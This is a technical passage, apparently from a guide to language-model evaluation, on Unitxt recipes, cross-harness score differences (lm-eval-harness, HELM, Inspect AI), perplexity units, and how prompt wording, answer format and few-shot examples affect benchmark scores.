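| Set `num_demos` to 0 | The ice-cream pair and its answer disappear | None |
| Remove `sys_prompt` | The sentence about being helpful disappears | None |
| Choose a plain-text `format` | The labels for user and agent disappear, but the question is worded the same | None |
| Choose another `template` | The instruction and the layout of the two texts change | The rule for reading replies may change |
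| Choose another sentence-similarity `card` | New sentence pairs appear in the same wording | None, but the reference ratings are new |

A recipe can also specify how to convert data that is not plain text into text. Unitxt's changelog, which Safety CLI reproduces, describes "serializers" that do this for tables and dialogues. For example, an evaluator can have a table written in Markdown with its rows in a random order.

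### Names, files and catalogues

The Unitxt catalogue stores each part as a JSON file. The part's name gives the file's location, with dots in place of slashes, so `cards.stsb` refers to `cards/stsb.json`. By default, Unitxt reports an error if an author tries to save a part under a name already in the catalogue.

The public catalogue is a folder in Unitxt's GitHub repository, and anyone can propose an addition. An organization can also set up a private catalogue, perhaps for confidential test questions, and register it with the library. The organization's recipes can then combine private and public parts. Outsiders can read such a recipe but need the private files to run it.

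Unitxt checks for duplicate names only in the catalogue where the author is saving a part. Two companies could each have a part called, say, `templates.qa.strict`, with different wording. A published recipe that uses parts from a private catalogue should therefore include the files for those parts.

Contributors can test a card before adding it to the catalogue. Unitxt's test function builds prompts with every template the card lists and prints three examples to inspect. It then scores random text, which should get close to 0 on most metrics, and text identical to a reference answer, which should get 1. This exposes metrics or conversion rules that cause right answers to be scored as wrong, but not errors in the answer key, because the function takes its right answers from that key.

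After that, a colleague with the same catalogue needs only the one-line recipe. The guide's recipe for its translation data specifies the card `cards.wmt.en_de` and five few-shot examples from a pool of 100. Its last setting, `template_card_index=0`, selects the first template listed in the card.

A recipe is shorter than an lm-eval-harness task file but harder to read on its own. The ARC file contains the wording of the prompt, whereas a reader has to look up `templates.text_similarity` to find its wording. The preview of lm-eval-harness 0.5.0 is closer to Unitxt's design because its prompt formats, such as `@cloze`, also separate the prompt's style from the dataset, though only four are built in.

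### One recipe in two harnesses

Bandel and colleagues designed Unitxt to work inside other software. To use it in lm-eval-harness, they wrote a task file with `unitxt/data` as the dataset and the recipe in the `dataset_name` field. Unitxt returned rows with finished prompts in a column called `source`, so the harness's template was just `{{source}}`. Registering Unitxt's metrics took about 30 more lines of code. The harness could then run kinds of tasks it had not supported before, such as finding names of people and places in a text.

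HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a harness from Stanford University, added Unitxt in September 2024. In *Advancing Customizable Benchmarking in HELM via Unitxt Integration*, Mai, Bandel and colleagues demonstrate the integration by running GPT-2 on ten questions from WNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Their recipe consists of a card and a template. They write that practitioners can use a recipe to reproduce an evaluation "with the exact same prompts" in several frameworks.

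That is a claim about prompts, and the post reports no side-by-side scores. Identical prompts help because differences in prompts account for many of the disagreements between evaluators. But a recipe covers only some of the steps between a question and a score. *Evaluation run lifecycle*, in HELM's documentation, describes a step that adds request settings, such as the temperature and stop sequences, to each prompt. Stanford NLP's list of HELM run settings also includes the maximum number of tokens and the model deployment (the host that runs the model). Lm-eval-harness has its own places to set these. To get the same score from one recipe in both harnesses, an evaluator has to match these settings by hand, along with the Unitxt version and the selection of questions.

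Different stop sequences can change a result even when the recipe and the harness are the same. The task file in the 2024 paper stops the model at an end-of-text marker. EleutherAI also documents a newer form of task, in which the file passes a recipe to a Python class. One version of the class written for Unitxt stops the model at the first line break. If a model starts its reply with a line break and then writes "2.5", Unitxt skips the empty line and reads 2.5 when it uses the paper's task file. With the class, the model stops before it writes the number, so Unitxt has nothing to read.

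Chat templates can cause a similar problem. A recipe's format may already have added labels for the user and the agent to the text. If the evaluator then applies the model's chat template through lm-eval-harness, the harness would wrap the whole text, including the labels and solved examples, in a single user message. Unitxt's own command-line program guards against this: its chat-template option selects a chat format for the recipe, and the program stops with an error if the recipe already contains a format.

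### What it takes to fix a run

A recipe is a list of names, so it specifies the same run only if the catalogue entries, library code and dataset behind those names stay the same.

Unitxt handles the first two fairly well for public parts. IBM's code builds the public catalogue's web address from the installed version number, so a user of version 1.12.0 who loads a part from there gets it as it stood at that release. Publishing the version number with the recipe therefore specifies both the catalogue entries and the code. Private catalogues aren't tied to the Unitxt version in this way, so their owners have to track versions themselves.

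The version number matters because updates have changed prompts and scores under unchanged names. IBM's notes for version 1.4.0 list a new multiple-choice template "which changes all QA datasets". Later releases brought these changes, among others:

- Version 1.9.0 changed the default format, which affected every recipe that didn't specify one.
- Version 1.12.0 changed which few-shot examples the software draws at random. The developers expected no effect on scores beyond random fluctuation.
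- The same version slightly changed the scores from Rouge and Meteor, two metrics that compare a text with a reference, and corrected a typing error in a system prompt for a Japanese model.

Unitxt's release notes do not always reliably show whether scores will change. Version 1.10.2, from July 2024, fixed mean reciprocal rank, a metric for search results, but its notes described the version as fully compatible with the previous release. The notes for version 1.10.3, released the same day, listed the same fix as an incompatible change that may alter scores.

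A recipe that leaves out the format depends on the current default, and one that sets `template_card_index=0` depends on the order of the templates in the card. Giving the template and the format by their full names makes the recipe slightly longer but removes both risks.

The dataset is the weakest point, as it is in lm-eval-harness. Unitxt's loader for the Hugging Face Hub lets card authors specify a dataset revision but doesn't require it, and the WMT16 card in the official guide doesn't specify one. IBM's notes for version 1.7.1 say the MMLU card was repaired after part of the dataset disappeared from the Hub. The developers added a card for FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, in May 2024 and removed it in July because the dataset was no longer on the Hub. Any FinanceBench recipe published in between would still specify the run correctly, but nobody could repeat that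 run from the Hub.

Unitxt's command-line program keeps a good record of the software. It stores the scores with the full command, the Unitxt version, the Python version, the operating system and the version of every installed package. It can also store the commit, which identifies the exact state of the code, but only if Unitxt is inside a Git repository, and an ordinary installation usually isn't. The program has no field for the dataset revision. If the card doesn't specify one, the record won't show which data the model was given, although users can also save the individual predictions.

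Changes in other software can also stop a recipe from working. The 2024 paper said users could load Unitxt data without installing the library, through a script stored on the Hub as `unitxt/data`. Hugging Face later ended support for such scripts in its `datasets` library. In August 2026, the Hub's page for Unitxt's script showed an error saying so, which makes this failure easier to notice than a changed default that alters the score. A reply in the forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* suggests installing a `datasets` version older than 4.0.0. Users can also install Unitxt and load recipes with its own function. The original task file for lm-eval-harness used the Hub script, so repeating an early run may require old versions of several packages.

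### A large menu or a single standard

In 2024, Mai and colleagues counted more than 400 datasets, 200 prompt templates and 80 metrics in the catalogue. Bandel and colleagues put the number of possible pipelines at over 100,000 and present this as a strength, which it is for research on prompts. Mai and colleagues describe changing a system prompt while keeping the instructions and few-shot examples constant, to measure the system prompt's effect alone. An evaluator who writes a separate script for each prompt could easily change something else by accident.

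The same variety makes published scores harder to compare. Suppose a dataset works with five templates, four formats and three system prompts, and evaluators use zero, one or five few-shot examples. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 recipes, and two papers that both report a score on "STS-B with Unitxt 1.12.0" may have used different ones. An lm-eval-harness task name at least points to a default prompt, which most users will keep. Unitxt users have to publish the whole recipe if they want others to be able to interpret their scores.

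A developer could also run all 180 and publish the one that gives its model the highest score. Unitxt doesn't prevent this, but neither does a harness with a single default, because developers can write their own task files. If the recipe is published, though, a critic can rerun the model with a different template and check whether the score changes much. A single default makes scores easier to compare but can hide how much they depend on the prompt. Results varied widely across the 26 configurations Parupudi tested, which suggests that this can be a serious omission.

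The disagreement is partly about who should choose how a benchmark is run. EleutherAI's maintainers pick a default for each benchmark and defend it. A catalogue lets evaluators make and record their own choices, but it cannot ensure that they make the same ones. Unitxt partly addresses this with catalogue entries for whole benchmarks. In an example on Unitxt's package page, a user runs `benchmarks.tool_calling` by name instead of assembling the parts. Such an entry could serve as a standard if enough evaluators agreed to use it, but the software cannot create that agreement.

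### Maintenance and use in 2026

Unitxt is still in use, but its development has slowed. The release history in IBM Research's *unitxt 1.26.9* (2026) lists 48 releases in 2024 and 28 in 2025, only one of them after early August. Two more followed in January 2026, then version 1.26.10 in May, which was still the latest in October. The library now covers images, speech and code as well as text and tables, and its command-line program can run models without another harness.

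Most of the evidence of current use comes from IBM and its partners. In November 2026, IBM's *Unitxt*, a page in the documentation for its Granite models, still recommended the library for evaluating them. Early in 2026, an employee of Red Hat, which IBM owns, asked Red Hat's engineers to package Unitxt. The *unitxt package update request* links the library to plans for Red Hat's AI evaluation software. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded, recommends lm-eval-harness for running evaluations and Unitxt for defining them. The integration with HELM is the main sign of interest from outside IBM and its partners, though one of Unitxt's lead developers co-wrote the announcement.

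Slower development means fewer releases, so a recipe is less likely to change meaning between two runs. But dataset owners will keep moving and editing their data, and users may have to wait longer for someone to repair the affected cards.

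## Why two harnesses give different scores for the same benchmark

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard, got its scores from lm-eval-harness, while Meta had adapted the code written by MMLU's creators. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports the results of running eight models through both programs and a third version of MMLU in HELM, Stanford's harness.

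### Three versions of MMLU

All three programs showed the model five solved examples, then a question with lettered options. Their prompts for a question about the 2008 financial crisis differed only slightly.

| Part of the prompt | Original code | HELM | lm-eval-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about us foreign policy." | The same, with an extra space | None |
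| Before the question | Nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | Nothing | Nothing | "Choices:" |
| Options | A. to D., with their text | A. to D., with their text | A. to D., with their text |
| Last line | "Answer:" | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |

The programs differed more in how they got an answer from the model:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would rather have written something else.
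- HELM had the model write its answer and gave credit only if it wrote the right letter.
- Lm-eval-harness compared the log-likelihoods of the four full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text of the option.

The weather question shows how one model can get different marks from the three methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Answer:" the model gives "The" a probability of 0.40, C (drought) 0.25, B (rain) 0.15, and A and D 0.02 each. The original code picks C and marks the question right. HELM marks it wrong because the model writes "The". lm-eval-harness also counts the probability of the rest of each answer, given its letter. If that is 0.5 for drought and 0.9 for rain, the full answers have probabilities of 0.125 and 0.135, so the harness picks rain and marks the question wrong.

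Hugging Face's results, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

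Falcon-40B ranks first under lm-eval-harness but third under both the original code and HELM. It leads LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points under lm-eval-harness and trails it by 7.8 points under the original code. Comparing the leaderboard's score for Falcon with the published score for LLaMA would have mixed results from two different versions of the test.

Lm-eval-harness also narrowed the gap between the best and worst scores, from 38 points under the original code to 19. LLaMA-65B lost almost 15 points, while the three weakest models gained between 7 and 10. Those three scored barely above chance (25%) when they had to choose a letter, but got about a third of the questions right when the text of the options counted too. Perhaps they had learned a little about the subjects but not how to answer with letters.

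The prompts also differed, so the experiment doesn't strictly isolate the scoring method. But HELM and the original code used different prompts too, and their scores were never more than 2.4 points apart, so the scoring method is the more likely cause of the large gaps. The five solved examples probably explain why those two sets of scores were so close, since a model whose prompt contains five single-letter answers will rarely start its own answer with "The".

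Hugging Face did not settle which method was best. It considered choosing the method with the highest average score, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible, and thought this was the original code's method. In its own table, however, HELM's average is slightly higher, at 42.6% against 42.3%. Hugging Face also worried that the original code might help weak models too much by limiting the choice to four letters. The table shows little sign of that, since two of the three weakest models did worse under the original code than under HELM. A more practical objection is that many closed models don't return the probabilities the original code needs.

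Hugging Face kept lm-eval-harness, and volunteers rewrote its MMLU task to follow the original code and match its scores. Hugging Face then began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. MMLU scores from before and after the rewrite aren't comparable, even though both came from lm-eval-harness.

### How HELM and Inspect AI specify an evaluation

In lm-eval-harness, most of these choices are set in a task file. HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), divides them among Python components. According to CRFM's *Code Structure*, a "scenario" loads the data and produces questions with reference answers. An "adapter" turns each question into requests to the model, with settings such as temperature and the number of few-shot examples. A "metric" computes the scores, and a "run spec" lists all three components.

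Users don't normally write the run spec themselves. They type a short run entry, and a Python function fills in the rest. The entry for the anatomy questions in MMLU, from Stanford CRFM's *Run Entries*, is:

```
mmlu:subject=anatomy,model=openai/gpt2
```

This line doesn't include the wording of the prompt or the way the model has to answer, and the documentation advises users to read the Python function to see which parameters it accepts. HELM can send a multiple-choice question in one request or send a separate request for each option, and it has different metrics for the two methods. Some stored runs do name the method, such as a Stanford CRFM (2024) run with `method=multiple_choice_joint` in its title. HELM also saves the full run spec and every request and response, so a reader with the files can see exactly what the model received.

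HELM's definitions are unlikely to change much because it entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new features and new evaluations on HELM's leaderboards. Volunteers will still fix significant bugs, but according to the policy, some scenarios may stop working as outside services change.

Inspect AI is the evaluation package of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. An Inspect task joins a dataset, a "solver" that produces an answer and a "scorer" that grades it. The solver can be a single call to the model. It can also be a chain of steps that adds a system message, asks the model to criticize its first answer and has it try again, or a whole agent with tools. The MMLU example in UK AISI's *Solvers* comes down to this, once the data is loaded:

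```
Task(
    dataset=task_dataset,
    solver=multiple_choice(),
    scorer=choice(),
)
```

Here `multiple_choice()` labels the options with letters, puts them in a built-in prompt and has the model write a reply. `choice()` then grades the reply. By default the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning, but `cot=True` switches to one that does. An evaluator can also supply a different prompt or shuffle the options when loading the data.

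| Choice | lm-eval-harness | HELM | Inspect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | `dataset_path` and the test split | Scenario | Dataset |
| Prompt | `doc_to_text` | Adapter | Solver |
| How the model answers a multiple-choice question | Usually log-likelihood of each option | Depends on the adapter's method | Written reply, with the standard solver |
| Grading | Filters and metric | Metric | Scorer |

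The same setting can matter in one package and do nothing in another. Greedy decoding affects what a model writes in Inspect's MMLU task, but it has no effect in a log-likelihood task, where the model writes nothing. Two evaluators who both report "greedy decoding, no examples" may therefore have used very different setups.

### One model in three packages

*SafetyRepro*, a comparison from May 2026, shows how much scores can differ between harnesses even when their settings match. It ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, through lm-eval-harness, HELM and Inspect. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA, the social-bias test BBQ, and ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognizes implicit hate speech. Not every harness came with all three benchmarks.

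| Benchmark | lm-eval-harness | HELM | Inspect AI | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | Not included | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |
| ToxiGen | 75.3% | Not included | Not included | None |

No package gave consistently higher scores than another. HELM's score was 6 points below Inspect's on TruthfulQA and almost 23 points above it on BBQ, so a reader couldn't correct for the difference by adding a fixed amount to one package's scores.

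The three packages determined the model's answers to TruthfulQA in different ways. lm-eval-harness ranked the benchmark's standard answers by log-likelihood. *SafetyRepro* describes HELM as joining each question to its possible answers and ranking the results, and Inspect as comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, using its own table to link letters to correct answers. The packages also formatted chat prompts differently. Measuring how much each difference contributed to the gap in scores would require editing the task definitions in all three packages to change one thing at a time, which *SafetyRepro* leaves for later work.

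The description of what Inspect did is also uncertain. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect's standard multiple-choice solver has the model write a reply rather than comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. The two methods can give different answers when the model's most likely first word isn't an answer letter, as in the MMLU case. The logged replies would show which method Inspect used.

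Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions. All used the same random seed, but the samples were not checked to see if they matched, and a shared seed does not guarantee that. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a local rerun of one HELM recipe with the same seed selected entirely different examples.

If two packages each draw 300 questions at random, independently of each other, the draw alone can make scores like those on TruthfulQA differ by up to about 8 points, and scores like those on BBQ by up to about 6, using a 95% interval. The 6-point gap between HELM and Inspect on TruthfulQA could therefore be due to chance, but the gaps of more than 20 points almost certainly aren't. This is a little less certain for BBQ, which covers several kinds of social bias, because a draw with more questions about one kind could shift the score further.

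A separate check in *SafetyRepro* also suggests that which questions are sampled has a modest effect. The check covered three models, each scored on three different 80% samples of the paper's TruthfulQA questions under four configurations. A model's score typically varied by 1.5 points between samples, and never by more than 3.8. The scoring method had a much larger effect. The paper's main experiment used only one harness and still found that configuration choices could reverse model rankings. Switching between written answers and log-likelihood moved this same Qwen model's TruthfulQA score by up to 46.8 points. That experiment used a compressed copy of the model, so the number doesn't carry over exactly, but the scoring method could easily account for a 22-point gap by itself.

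The paper used versions of all three packages that were old by the time it appeared. It used lm-eval-harness 0.4.5, when 0.4.12 was current. It lists HELM as "0.5.5+". Ecosyste.ms dates version 0.5.7 to August 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *crfm-helm 0.5.16* (2026) came out in April 2026. The paper's version of Inspect, 0.3.21, is older than 0.3.63, which UK AISI's changelog dates to February 2025. Current versions might give larger or smaller gaps. The result is best read as one example of what can happen when evaluators match the settings but not the task definitions. Testing one model on two benchmarks isn't enough to establish how large such gaps usually are.

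### Perplexity per token, word and byte

Tools can disagree even where there is no answer to choose or extract. Perplexity, introduced above as a measure of how well a model predicts a text, depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the text itself. But it is an average, and tools average over different units. If L is the total negative log-likelihood of a text with T tokens, W words and B bytes, then

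PPL per token = exp(L/T), PPL per word = exp(L/W), PPL per byte = exp(L/B)

The 100-byte text from the earlier example has 25 tokens and a total negative log-likelihood of 40 nats. If it has 16 words, the same prediction has a perplexity of 4.95 per token, 12.18 per word and 1.49 per byte.

Perplexity per token depends on the tokenizer. *Megatron-LM* (2019) instead calculates perplexity per word on WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles that came already split into words. Earlier models had predicted WikiText word by word, so using the original word count made newer models comparable with them.

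Researchers often use WikiText perplexity to check how much compressing a model has reduced its quality. GPTQ, a widely used method for storing a model's weights in fewer bits, comes with a script that reports perplexity per token. Lm-eval-harness reports it per word and per byte, and Inspect's perplexity scorers, according to UK AISI, report it per token and per sequence. Batzner and colleagues compared the GPTQ script with lm-eval-harness on two of Meta's older models.

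| Model | GPTQ script, per token | lm-eval-harness, per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Someone who compared Llama's perplexity of 5.47 per token in one paper with 8.79 per word in another, without noticing the units, might conclude that the second team had damaged the model. The unit also affects how Llama compares with OPT, since its perplexity is half of OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word. Part of Llama's apparent lead per token comes from its tokenizer, which splits the text into more tokens and so averages the same total loss over more of them.

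Batzner and colleagues state that the total L is identical in both columns and that only the denominator differs. This can be checked. If L is the same, then

T/W = ln(PPL per word) / ln(PPL per token)

For Llama this gives 2.174/1.699, or 1.28 tokens per word, and for OPT 2.509/2.385, or 1.05.

Llama's tokenizer produces about 1.39 tokens per word on the WikiText-2 test text. *Spectral-MoE* (2026) reports 341,469 tokens for this text, and *Megatron-LM* counts 245,566 words in the test text of the larger WikiText-103, which is the same text (Hugging Face's dataset card lists 4,358 rows for both test sets). *Spectral-MoE* cuts the text into blocks of 2,048 tokens, and *Any-Precision LLM* (2024) describes the same block length as the GPTQ paper's practice.

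With that ratio, changing the denominator from tokens to words would raise Llama's perplexity from 5.47 to 10.6, well above the 8.79 that lm-eval-harness reported. The total must have been about 8% lower in the harness run, so the denominator explains why the per-word figure is higher but not its exact size. The evidence from OPT is similar but less direct. *Megatron-LM* counted 1.10 tokens per word on a cleaned-up version of the text, using the same kind of vocabulary as OPT. At that ratio, OPT's perplexity per word would be 13.8 instead of 12.29.

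The scores most likely differ because the two programs scored different text. WikiText has spaces around punctuation, as in "dogs , cats", and the harness removes many of them before passing the text to the model. It then divides the total loss by the number of words in the original text, according to a copy of its code on Hugging Face. In this example, the model has to predict "dogs, cats", but the harness still counts the comma as a word and divides by three. The cleaned text looks more like ordinary writing and usually takes fewer tokens, and both should lower the total loss.

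The programs also give the model different amounts of context. GPTQ-style scripts join the test set into one string and cut it into blocks, so a block can begin in the middle of an article. The harness's task treats the test set as 62 separate documents (*zip2zip++*, 2026) and by default cuts a document only if it exceeds the model's context limit. For Llama 2, that limit is 4,096 tokens, twice the length of a GPTQ block.

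The amount of context before each token can make a large difference by itself. In Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, GPT-2 Large has a perplexity per token of 19.44 on WikiText-2 when the text is split into blocks that don't overlap. With the same model, text and unit, it falls to 16.44 when each block overlaps the previous one by half, so that most tokens have at least 512 others before them. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) found that input length also biases the results for compressed models.

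A reader can convert between perplexity per token and perplexity per word only if both programs scored the same text with the same context. Researchers who want to measure how much compression has degraded a model can avoid the conversion by running the original and compressed versions through the same script. The difference between the two scores is meaningful whichever unit the script uses, but neither score can be compared with one from another paper unless the text, context and unit all match.

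## Prompt wording, answer format and few-shot examples

Evaluators who agree on a harness, a dataset and a scoring rule still have to agree on a prompt. Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different scores, because a model's output depends on every token, including punctuation and line breaks that a person would ignore.

An evaluator can change the formatting of the weather question without changing the task, for example by writing "QUESTION:" instead of "Question:" or putting semicolons between the options. The model then receives different tokens.

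The evaluator can also change the answer format, so that the model has to pick the letter C instead of completing the text with "drought". The model then needs the additional skill of matching each letter to its option.

Finally, the evaluator can choose different few-shot examples or reorder them. A set of examples can contain accidental patterns. For example, if the last three examples all have the answer B, a model may be more likely to answer B.

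### Formatting alone

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of surface formatting alone. They wrote rules that generate equivalent formats by changing capitals, separators, spacing and numbering style, but never the words. For example, "Passage: … || Answer: …" could become "PASSAGE: … || ANSWER: …".

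They drew ten formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The few-shot examples and their order stayed fixed, so they could not explain any differences. For formats p₁ to pₙ and a dataset D, the spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst:

spread = max m(pᵢ, D) − min m(pᵢ, D)

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across the open models and numbers of examples tested. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. GPT-3.5, a closed model, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

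The most quoted figure, 76 points, describes one model on one task. The median of 7.5 points is a better guide to what an evaluator should have expected in 2023, and it was already larger than the gap between many competing models. Testing ten formats also gives only a lower bound on the spread, since an eleventh could score higher or lower than all of them.

Sclar and colleagues also found that a format that suited one model often did not suit another. Giving every model the same format therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the format may favour one of them.

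### Completing the text or picking a letter

Changing the form of the answer can have an even larger effect. On ARC-Easy, Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, scored 72.4% with the cloze prompt and 26.5% when it had to choose a letter. The 95% interval around the lower score is about 1.8 points either way, so that score is consistent with random guessing. The researchers read the model's completions and found that it was failing to follow the lettered format, although its cloze score shows that it could recognize many of the right answers.

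They point out that if the GPT-3 paper had introduced lettered answer choices instead of the cloze prompt, researchers might have wrongly decided that the model's training data was worthless and spent months looking for the fault.

Biderman and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with five models on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, without few-shot examples. For MMLU, both prompts listed the lettered options, and the harness scored either the full text of each answer or only its letter.

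| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letter | MMLU, full text | MMLU, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 67.1% |

Answering by letter lowered the scores of the two weakest models and greatly raised those of the two strongest. A likely reason is that the cloze prompt for ARC omits the options, so the model has to assign a high probability to the exact wording of the right answer without seeing the alternatives. The lettered prompt shows the options, so a model that can handle letters can compare all four. On ARC-Challenge, switching from cloze to letters widened Mistral-7B's lead over Llama-2-7B from 6.6 points to 29.6.

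Biderman and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt affects rankings as well as scores. In this table, however, the order hardly changes as long as every model gets the same prompt. Only GPT-NeoX and Falcon swap places, on ARC-Challenge, and both score at about chance when they have to choose letters. Mixing formats distorts comparisons far more. Comparing Mixtral's cloze score from one paper with Mistral-7B's letter score from another would put Mistral-7B, the weaker model, almost 16 points ahead.

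### 6,552 prompts for every question

Most studies of prompts change one or two aspects of the prompt at a time. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied five together, using an extended version of Unitxt to build the prompts.

| What changes | Examples | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the options | Roman numerals, ordinary numbers | 6 |
| Separator between options | Semicolon, vertical bar | 7 |
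| Order of the options | Original order, correct answer first | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | "The following are multiple-choice questions about…" | 13 |
| Few-shot examples | None, five | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 6,552 prompts for each question. Habba and colleagues took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and ran five open models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on every prompt. That makes 7,800 × 6,552 × 5, or about 256 million replies, each stored with its log-probabilities and score. The runs took about 5,000 hours of GPU time and would have cost more than $25,000 on a cloud service. Other researchers can now use the stored replies to study prompts without paying for the runs again.

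OLMoE's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. This range probably reflects the order of the options more than the formatting. HellaSwag has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%, and a score of 1% means the model systematically picked wrong answers. That can happen if the evaluator always puts the right answer in a position the model rarely picks. Conversely, a model that tends to pick the first option will score very high if the right answer always comes first. Ordinary benchmarks vary the position of the right answer, so few evaluators would see a range this extreme.

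Averages over many prompts are more informative. When Habba and colleagues averaged over the other four dimensions, changing the instruction's wording still moved Mistral's accuracy by 8 points. The best answer labels also varied by model. OLMoE did best with Greek letters, while Mistral did better with two other kinds.

In 35 of MMLU's 57 subjects, Mistral's score with the original instructions was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts. A published score that uses the usual wording may therefore be higher than the same model would get with most equivalent wordings.

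Habba and colleagues also tested ways to find a good prompt with a limited number of samples. Choosing the best value for each prompt dimension separately worked better than taking the best complete prompt tried so far, until the number of samples reached tens of millions. This suggests that the effects of the dimensions partly add up. On some questions, the prompt made no difference to whether a model answered correctly.

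### What few-shot examples do

In DOVE, adding five solved examples made scores less dependent on the rest of the prompt, but accuracy still varied by more than 20 points on every dataset in the published comparison. The examples made little difference on Social IQa, a test of social common sense, or on the law questions in MMLU-Pro. Each range runs from the best to the worst of thousands of prompts, so it is bound to be wide, but comparing the ranges with and without examples is still fair.

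DOVE measures the effect of including examples, but not the effect of which examples are chosen. Biderman and colleagues warn that the choice alone can change a score significantly, and Sclar and colleagues fixed both the choice and the order of examples because they expected both to matter. An evaluator who reports only "five-shot" therefore leaves out which examples were used and in what order.

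Examples also make prompts longer, which can push them past a length limit. An early version of the code behind *SafetyRepro* limited prompts to 2,048 tokens and cut any excess from the end, where the test question was. In some runs with several examples, the model therefore never received the question. The corrected code cuts from the beginning, so the model loses the first few examples instead.

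### Four prompts for GPQA-Diamond

Most of these results come from models that answer immediately. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond. The table lists the four library prompts mentioned earlier.

| Library | Prompt | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval-harness | Asks for the correct answer, lists the choices and ends with "Let's think step by step:" | None | 0 |
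| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line with "Answer:" and a letter, then gives the question | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Gives the question and options, then asks for a letter as the final answer | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | The same as simple-evals, but without the request to think step by step | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

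Lm-eval-harness also has GPQA templates for other kinds of evaluation. The four in the table differ in wording and punctuation, but all have the model write a reply and choose from lettered options. These differences are smaller than the change from cloze to lettered options.

With different prompts and temperatures, gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80%. Epoch AI reports that these differences were not statistically significant, and the size of the benchmark shows why. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

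SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.77, the middle of the range, and n = 198, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/198) = 0.030, or 3.0 points. A single score of 77% therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 83%, which contains the whole range.

Comparing two scores requires combining their standard errors. These are 3.1 points at 74% and 2.8 points at 80%, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.1² + 2.8²) = 4.2 points. The 6-point gap is 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 required by a conventional significance test. It is also the gap between the lowest and highest of several scores, which chance makes larger than the gap between two scores picked in advance.

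This calculation slightly overstates how much of the difference between scores noise could explain, because it treats the scores as coming from separate samples of questions. Every setting used the same 198 questions, so some of the sampling error cancels out. Epoch AI's finding that repeated runs of a single implementation varied by a similar amount is more direct evidence for noise.

Even so, the test can't show that prompts have no effect. Noise large enough to produce a 6-point gap could easily hide a real difference of 2 or 3 points, which would matter when two leading models' scores are that close. Detecting a difference that small would take more questions or many more runs.

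### Reasoning models in 2026

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three prompts for each question. One simply asked for the answer, one described an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and one required a reply of only a single letter. The models could reason before answering under all three prompts.

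No model's accuracy differed significantly between the prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Ku also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of their tests. This is much stronger evidence that the prompts produce similar accuracy than a non-significant difference on 198 questions.

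Ku's results also show that a difference between prompts on a small sample may not hold on a larger one. On a separate test of 77 questions, a small model based on Llama scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the larger set it scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

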